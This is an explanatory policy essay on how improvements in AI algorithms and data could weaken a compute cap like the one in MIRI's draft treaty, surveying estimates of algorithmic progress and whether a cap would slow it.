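# Restricting research on AI algorithms and efficiency under an agreement to limit compute

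## What does a limit on computing power control, and what does it leave free?

A limit on computing power ("compute") is one of the main ideas for slowing or halting the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement. Signatory governments would track the specialised chips on which companies build AI systems and forbid anyone to use more than a set amount of computation on a single system. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have worked out proposals in some detail. One of these, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pairs the limit on compute with a limit on research into better methods of building AI. Better methods get the same result from less computation, so progress in methods can weaken a compute limit even while everyone obeys it. Restricting research is also much more contentious than restricting chips,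 because it limits what people may study and write.

### Training, inference and chips

Most leading AI systems rest on deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a deep-learning model as a network of simple processing units, with numbers called weights that set the strength of the connections between them. During training, an algorithm runs through very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question or write a program. The data, labour and compute for training a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

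Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats training compute as a rough proxy for what the resulting model can do, and hardware speed as a sign of what a given set of chips could train.

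These chips are mostly graphics processing units, which perform many calculations at once and which developers connect by the thousand in data centres. A common yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2026, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of global capacity at the end of 2025.

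A large part of the case for controlling chips is that such a count is possible. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and space. An owner can physically keep others away from a chip, and inspectors can measure a cluster's computing capacity. Very few firms can make the hardware. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this fabrication requires. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, concedes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

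Algorithms and data have none of these properties. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, and copying it costs almost nothing.

A second reason to limit compute is that regulators have nothing better to measure in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Tests of finished models come too late to prevent training, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that they can miss dangers the testers did not think to look for.

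### What better methods do to a fixed amount of computation

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI development, along with data and algorithms. "Algorithms" covers everything from the model's architecture to the procedure that adjusts its weights. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, or raises the capability that a given amount of compute can produce.

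A design called *mixture of experts* is a simple example. An ordinary network uses all of its weights on every input, while a mixture of experts sends each input only to the most relevant parts of the model. According to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), this reduces the computing power needed while performance stays strong. A model with eight equal parts that uses two for each input does about a quarter of the arithmetic it would do using all eight. If the results were equally good, researchers would credit the design with a compute-equivalent gain of four, meaning that it cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of four.

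Many such gains, large and small, multiply together. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a measurement showing that, by 2019, better methods had reduced the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, by 97.7%. This is a compute-equivalent gain of more than 40.

Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance as *p = f(b)*, where *p* is performance, *b* is the compute budget in operations, and *f* represents the state of the art in algorithms. Over time *f* improves, so the same *b* yields a higher *p*. They distinguish two effects of this improvement. The "performance effect" is that a developer with a fixed budget can train better and better models. The "access effect" is that a fixed level of performance costs less and less, so more people can reach it.

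A compute cap, meaning a ceiling on the FLOP of one training run, limits *b* but not *f*, so both effects continue under the cap. The performance effect raises the capability a developer can lawfully reach at the ceiling, and the access effect lets people reach any given capability with fewer chips. Cheaper hardware makes cheating easier because more people can afford a run of a given size, but it does not change what a run of that size can produce.

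### The cap in MIRI's draft

MIRI expects that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. It therefore sets strict thresholds. A reader who thinks the danger is smaller might choose different ones, and Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses that need further study. But the agreement's structure would be much the same with other thresholds.

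| Compute in one training run | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | About 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars | More than 2 years |

A separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Anyone can download many of those models, so governments could hardly prevent their use, but they could try to prevent large modifications.

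These figures are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the international report's estimate that the largest runs of that year probably passed 10^26. The cap would thus reduce the compute used in the largest training runs by a factor of 100 or more. Scher and colleagues chose a level below the state of the art partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms.

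A limit on FLOP needs a companion rule on hardware, because inspectors can't count the operations on a machine they don't know about. The draft requires governments to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors monitor its use. Sixteen H100s, roughly a millionth of the world's stock, cost around $500,000 in 2025. That is far more than a hobbyist could afford, though MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory.

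The limit of 16 H100s follows from the thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work at 8-bit precision, which doubles their peak speed, and that they achieve half of that peak in practice. These adjustments cancel, so the cluster performs 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations per second. At that rate, the largest permitted undeclared cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored band begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the prohibited band begins. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at the same rate per chip would reach the prohibited band in under three hours, so the draft has inspectors check what the declared chips are doing as well as where they are.

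The cap limits operations, but the dangers that motivate it come from capabilities, and the capabilities that a given number of operations can produce depend on the training methods of the time. Suppose that methods for training general-purpose models improved by a factor of 40, as those for image recognition did between 2012 and 2019. This figure is only for scale, and nothing guarantees such a gain. A developer who stayed at 10^24 FLOP could then match what takes 4 × 10^25 today, a level that few models had reached by 2025. The two-year run on 16 unmonitored chips would take about 18 days. With a gain of 100, a run of 10^22 FLOP could do everything that 10^24 can do today, and it would fall below the reporting threshold.

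If the compute limit stays fixed while training methods improve, developers can train more and more capable models under it. How soon this matters depends on the pace of improvement, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about threefold a year. Governments could lower the thresholds, and the draft agreement sets up a technical body with the power to do so. They could also try to slow the improvement in methods.

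A cap on training also leaves inference free. MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models, under supervision if the cluster is large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refinements after the main training stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A new technique of the second kind could make an old model more capable without a training run, so the cap would not apply. The methods for distinguishing inference from training also depend on how training is currently done. Training in 2025 needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so inspectors could prevent it by requiring slow cables, but this would stop working if someone found a way to train over them.

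### Doing, publishing and applying research

A government that wants to keep better methods from weakening a cap on computing power can restrict research, the sharing of results, or their use in training, and it can restrict any one of these without the others. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new training procedure would need half as many operations. She first has to work out the idea and test it, perhaps on small models. She may then publish the result, teach it, or tell a colleague. The procedure produces a more capable system only when somebody applies it in a training run of some size.

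MIRI's draft covers all three, with a ban on doing the most sensitive research, a ban on sharing it, and a list of approved techniques for training runs. These measures have different effects, though people often argue for or against "restricting research" as if it were a single measure. A rule against publishing slows the spread of a method, but whoever found it can still use it. A rule against doing the research would, if it worked, prevent the method from being developed at all, but enforcing it requires knowing what people are working on, and that work may leave few physical traces.

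A rule on which techniques developers may use in training is the most similar to the compute cap, since it applies in the same data centers. Under the draft, a developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over the training code and data beforehand, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The inspectors do not have to judge whether an unfamiliar technique is an improvement, because the run cannot go ahead if it uses any technique not on the list. For runs of this size, the agreement would therefore restrict the methods as well as the amount of computation. Researchers could in principle remain free to invent and publish what they liked without increasing the capability of the models that anyone may lawfully train in this range.

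This protection applies only where computing is monitored, so it does not cover hidden clusters, countries outside the agreement, or runs below 10^22 FLOP. In runs that small, developers may use any technique they have, and no inspector reads the code.

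## How fast do better algorithms lower the computing power needed?

Researchers express the pace of algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Their central estimates range from about 1.6 to about 60. Some of this spread reflects uncertainty from poor data, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

### Fitting performance against compute and date

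The most direct way to measure the gain is to retrain old and new models and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same score. Hernandez and Brown did this with 15 re-implemented image classifiers to get the more than 40-fold gain since AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* notes that the result depends heavily on the target score. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, since early models could reach it with some extra compute, but they seem to explain almost all the progress if the target is hard.

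Later studies fit a curve to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate capability to training compute with the formula

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a capability score, *F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If an old and a new model have the same score, then *k* ln *F*₁ + *b*₁ = *k* ln *F*₂ + *b*₂. Rearranging gives the compute-equivalent gain:

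*F*₁ / *F*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *k*)

To get scores that span several years, they combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated *b* for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly gain is therefore a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

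Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train. A year later, a developer could match its score with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer used 10^24 FLOP again, the new model would score 0.297 points higher, a little over half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on this scale.

The weak point of the estimate is *k*, which is based on only twelve models. The three families gave values between 0.12 and 0.20, and because *k* appears in an exponent, this modest difference leads to yearly gains anywhere from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from a factor of 1, meaning no algorithmic progress, to a factor of 50.

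The standard earlier estimate is lower. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, looked at how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next piece of text in three standard collections. They began with a known "scaling law",

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of weights, *D* the amount of training text, *E* the error that no model can remove, and the other letters constants. They then let each weight and each piece of text count for more every year, at a constant exponential rate. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the two rates combine into one rate for compute. On their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

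That interval now looks too narrow. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a review of the evidence, puts the range at 1.5 to 64 times a year after an update of the data. The review also reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 model wrongly assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

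### The fastest and slowest estimates

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which does not use a formula for capability. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median slope gives a factor of 16 per year, while an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line gives 57, which the title rounds to 60.

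Individual trend lines show the compute needed falling by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which its developer trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered the same score band with far less, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and one other contested model, the weighted average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's own judgement is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall roughly 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

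Experiments give much lower estimates than statistical studies. For *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Together, newer recipes and data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.57 a year. Because Patel and Han controlled which recipe went with which data, they avoided most of the guesswork in the statistical studies. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the ceiling in MIRI's draft, and they warn that many improvements matter only in larger models.

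In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also ran small experiments and extrapolated the results to about 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The revised version accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over a similar period, but they warned against taking that total literally because they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

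### What each estimate counts

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, very small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.65×, experimental noise only |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly model design, no gains from data, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | No single range |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, including better data, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (updated) |
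| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models, distilled models left out | About 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | Personal best guess for all training methods | About 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up with existing models, distillation included, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |

Catching up is different from moving the frontier. Scher asks about catching up, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the best capability that anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catching up is probably easier, because followers know the goal is possible and may know the leader's methods. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using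 3% of its training compute.

When a model is distilled from a larger one, estimates of its training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher included them, arguing that developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice seems right for a compute cap as long as stronger models remain available. MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models, so a developer under the cap could use the stronger ones to train its own and catch up quickly. Distillation would help much less in surpassing them, so the slower rate of progress at the frontier would then be the better guide.

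The estimates also differ on how much of the gain came from better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not tell whether newer models made better use of their training text or had better text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data explained most of the gain, though he saw signs that new training methods and model designs had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's experiments support him for small models. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Larger models may depend less on carefully chosen text, so data's share of the gain could be different at the frontier.

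A comparison in *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, points to a similar conclusion. A recent small model called nanochat matches GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but it costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay attributes this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (6×), better data (8×), better learning algorithms (5×) and better use of the chips (2.5×). These factors are rough guesses by a writer who says they are not an expert. Excluding hardware, they multiply to a 100× gain over seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

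Under a rule that counts the operations in a training run, it makes no difference whether a permitted model improves through better training text or a better algorithm. The threefold rate in MIRI's draft is probably too low for a cap on all training, because it matches the estimate for pre-training alone, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A 60-fold rate is probably too high, because it rests on a few extreme cases and on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests. Epoch AI's tenfold figure is only one analyst's guess, but it covers the right set of methods and has a suitably wide range.

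### Sudden jumps

A few large advances account for much of the total decline in the computing power needed, so an annual rate makes the decline look steadier than it is. The best-known advance is the transformer, a 2017 model design that replaced earlier networks in almost all language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added a term to their formula that applies only to transformers, and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). At their average rate, a gain of that size would take nearly two years. If a government lowered a compute cap each year in line with the average, a similar advance could leave the cap that far behind.

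Most other changes bring small gains. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced parts of a small transformer one at a time, and most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of network, but the complete modern design achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and part of that gain appears only in large training runs.

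Developers can also lower the compute needed without a new model design. In 2022 researchers found that developers had been dividing their compute badly between larger models and more training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that correcting this cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four.

### Gains outside pre-training

The 2024 estimate leaves out gains from refinements after pre-training, such as rewarding a model for correct answers, and from longer computation before each response. According to the few available figures, collected in Epoch AI's review, a single post-training technique has usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. For early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about 10 times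 more training compute.

Part of the gain from reasoning comes from shifting compute from training to inference, because reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. Scher's figures use each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but don't count this extra compute. They therefore overstate progress in reducing total compute, but are a more accurate measure of what a training cap allows, because such a cap does not count inference.

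Nobody has a reliable trend for post-training, since companies rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Patel and Han, whose own experiments cover only pre-training, note that a large share of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning (the training by reward described above), so this is a serious gap in the data.

Some techniques, such as FlashAttention, make training faster on the same chips without changing the number of operations (FLOP). They don't weaken a ceiling on FLOP, but they would help someone training on a small undeclared cluster. MIRI's calculation for 16 chips already assumes the chips run at half their peak speed, so better use of them could at most double the output at the same numerical precision.

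### Who gains from greater efficiency

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of an improvement in efficiency. The access effect is that many more people can afford an existing capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021, partly because hardware had become cheaper. The performance effect is that developers with large budgets can apply the improved methods to much larger runs and reach capabilities that nobody has reached before.

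Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the developers with the most compute and spread to others later. In the interval, governments and the leading developers can test the new models and prepare defences. Faster algorithmic progress shortens this interval. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about 4.2 years to match what the leader can do today. At a factor of 6 it would take 2.6 years, and at 16 only 1.7. These figures assume that everyone has the same methods. Leaders often keep their best methods secret, which lengthens the delay, but a leader who publishes a model's weights ends it at once.

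The leader also keeps improving during those years, and whether the gap ever closes depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially, while both benefit from the same better algorithms and hardware. The gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of questions answered correctly, but the richer developer can stay ahead indefinitely on a measure without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The access effect will in time let small developers build a model that could help someone carry out a particular attack, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

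## Would a compute cap slow algorithmic progress by itself?

Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so a limit on compute restricts their experiments as well as the models they can build. However, published papers suggest that many past methods took little compute to develop, so a cap might not prevent similar work unless governments also restricted what researchers could study. A cap would have more effect on some of the most valuable methods, which seem to deliver most of their gains only in large training runs.

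### How much compute past discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The methods include model designs, ways of preparing text, training procedures and techniques for spreading a run over many chips. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

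He then asked how many of these methods researchers could have developed under various compute limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. MIRI's draft is more permissive than either. According to Barnett's figures, 24 of the 36 papers used less than 10^22 FLOP for all their experiments combined, and the draft does not require a report even for a single run of that size. None reached 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for one run.

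Nine of the methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these are more efficient ways to do the same arithmetic, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check that the results were still good. Some needed many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a technique for using memory more efficiently when many chips train one model, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Barnett could determine what hardware was used for 23 of the 36 methods, and eight of these took more than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared. Nearly all eight are techniques for training across many chips, which would be little use to someone with a small cluster.

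Among methods that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in the original paper grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trend continued until 2028, the median new method would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop, and Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress. But the trend may reflect the compute researchers had more than the compute they needed. Papers whose authors had faster hardware tended to use more FLOP, and Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

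Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which may have used a great deal of compute, and later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models. He therefore treats them as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could probably have used less. The catalogue covers only published pre-training methods, so it omits the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

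Barnett works at MIRI, which favours restricting research, and he concludes that compute limits would probably have to be combined with other measures, such as legal ones. His data support the narrower claim that many useful methods took little compute to develop. They don't show how much progress a limit would have prevented, because he counts every method equally, regardless of how much compute it saved. The half of the methods that a limit would have blocked could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

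### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the compute a method saves depends on the size of the training run. They started with ablation experiments on a transformer with 3.6 million weights, replacing one component at a time and comparing the compute needed to reach the same prediction error.

Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gave a factor of 1.67. A better way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a newer version of the function that each processing unit applies gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

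Together with the switch to transformers, these changes make up the 7.9-fold gain in small models. For methods that were hard to test, published estimates add factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The combined gain is only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in scale. They trained three families of models, each in a range of sizes from about 1.6 million weights up to at most 29 million. One family consisted of modern transformers, and another of "retro" transformers, with four components changed back to older versions. The third consisted of LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. For each family they tuned the training procedure and fitted the curve

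*L* − *E* = *c* / *F*^α

where *L* is the prediction error, *E* the error that no model can remove, *F* the training compute and *c* a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly the error falls as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs.

The first two values are close, so the newer components save roughly the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The lower value for LSTMs means the transformer's advantage grows with scale. If an LSTM trained with *F* operations reaches the same error as a transformer trained with fewer, the two fitted curves imply a compute-equivalent gain proportional to *F*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *F*^0.28. The gain therefore almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments it rose from 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues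 extrapolate gains of about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023.

They found one other scale-dependent improvement, a better division of compute between model size and training text, which developers adopted in 2022. It matters little in small training runs but more as runs get larger, and they calculate a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels. Together the two changes account for a factor of about 1,300 out of a total of 3,360, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same.

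If this is right, much of what looked like a steady supply of new methods was the effect of applying a few methods in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. The models' efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it shows no improvement against ordinary transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those. A cap that stopped runs from growing would also stop this kind of apparent progress, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

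The weakness of this argument is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Training a model with 29 million weights on 40 pieces of text per weight, the ratio used in the experiments, takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figures assume that the same curves hold up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curve fixed to its measured value at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so their large share is better supported than the total.

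Other errors could affect that share. Developers have spent years learning to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their reconstruction stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

Barnett estimated how much compute researchers used to develop a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute the method saves at different scales. A method can take little compute to develop and still save the most in large runs, as the transformer did. According to Barnett, all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine less than a tenth as fast as an H100. MIRI's draft leaves 16 H100s undeclared, and these could do that much computation in about 42 minutes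 at the speed MIRI assumes. The draft's cap could not have prevented the transformer's discovery, but a low enough cap would have kept developers from getting most of its benefit.

The experiments behind the 2022 finding about model size and training text used much more compute, about 10^23 FLOP in total. The earlier, mistaken rule had come partly from experiments on models that were too small, so a strict limit might well have delayed the correction.

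Researchers also have to recognise that a method is worth pursuing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look unimpressive in a small test, and that some methods might make small models worse but large ones better. Researchers under a cap could discard such a method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at 2026 levels of compute, so someone inventing the transformer at that scale would need less skill to see its value than with less compute.

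Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out two simple models of how algorithms and compute combine. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the training compute and *C* the capability of the resulting AI system. The conventional model is

*C* = *A* × *T*

Here, doubling the quality of the algorithms always doubles capability, whatever the amount of compute. If a cap holds *T* fixed, capability still rises as fast as the algorithms improve. The alternative is an extreme form of scale dependence:

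*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms now help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose that *T* is fixed at 10, in arbitrary units. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 leaves capability at *T*², or 100, until compute increases.

Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's results rule out the first formula as a description of progress so far, but they also give a reason to doubt the second as a forecast. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting limit, they would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Data from a period of rapidly growing compute can't show how much they would find.

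The level of the cap matters too. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3,360-fold total gain. Developers under that ceiling could keep using transformers and the improved division of compute at a scale where both work very well. They would lose only the extra gains from larger runs and any method that needs more than 10^24 FLOP to be useful.

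Forethought roughly estimates how far a much lower limit would have slowed progress. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months while runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress that remained with compute fixed came from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would be more effective than MIRI assumes, and that there would be correspondingly less need to restrict research. This inference seems sound if future methods are like past ones, though Forethought itself calls the matter uncertain. Efficiency would also still improve under the cap, but more slowly.

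### Methods that help small models too

Some methods clearly work without much compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided major advances into those that mainly help large models and those that help at any scale. They tested several on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps it took to reach the same error with and without each advance.

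| Method tested | Expected to depend on scale? | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings | No | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | No | 3.48× | 1.80× |

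A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient. The first two methods reduce the memory or computation needed for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to the others. Both made the smaller model considerably worse but did little harm to the larger one, so researchers who could test only the smaller model would have had good reason to reject them.

The results for the other methods show that small models can gain substantially from better algorithms, but they are weaker evidence that such gains are independent of scale. The combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to tell whether it would level off or disappear in larger models. The runs were also short compared with full training of the standard model, which takes about 600,000 steps, so some of these gains may come from faster learning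 at the start.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware might slow algorithmic progress but could not stop it. Their tests support the claim that limits could not stop it, because at least some improvements need no large runs. But developers already use these methods, and the tests cannot show how many similar ones remain to be found. Sanderson and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Llama model of similar or lower performance took 30.8 million on better chips. That comparison shows how much computing good methods can save, though it combines the effects of several methods and the hardware differed. It is weak evidence about progress under MIRI's cap, because DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that cap.

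Researchers disagree about which methods depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 times and think the method helps most in runs above 10^23 FLOP. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. If either is right, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of past progress depended on scale. But both gains occur well below MIRI's ceiling, so developers could still obtain them under the cap.

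The evidence is thinnest for post-training. Gundlach and colleagues measured how compute-equivalent gains change with the size of the run for pre-training, but nobody has done so for reinforcement learning. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because training can reward a model only when it succeeds at a task, and small models may succeed too rarely. It also cites studies in which small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. By contrast, another study it cites found that filtering training text helps small runs but becomes counterproductive with enough compute. Developers could still benefit from such methods under a cap.

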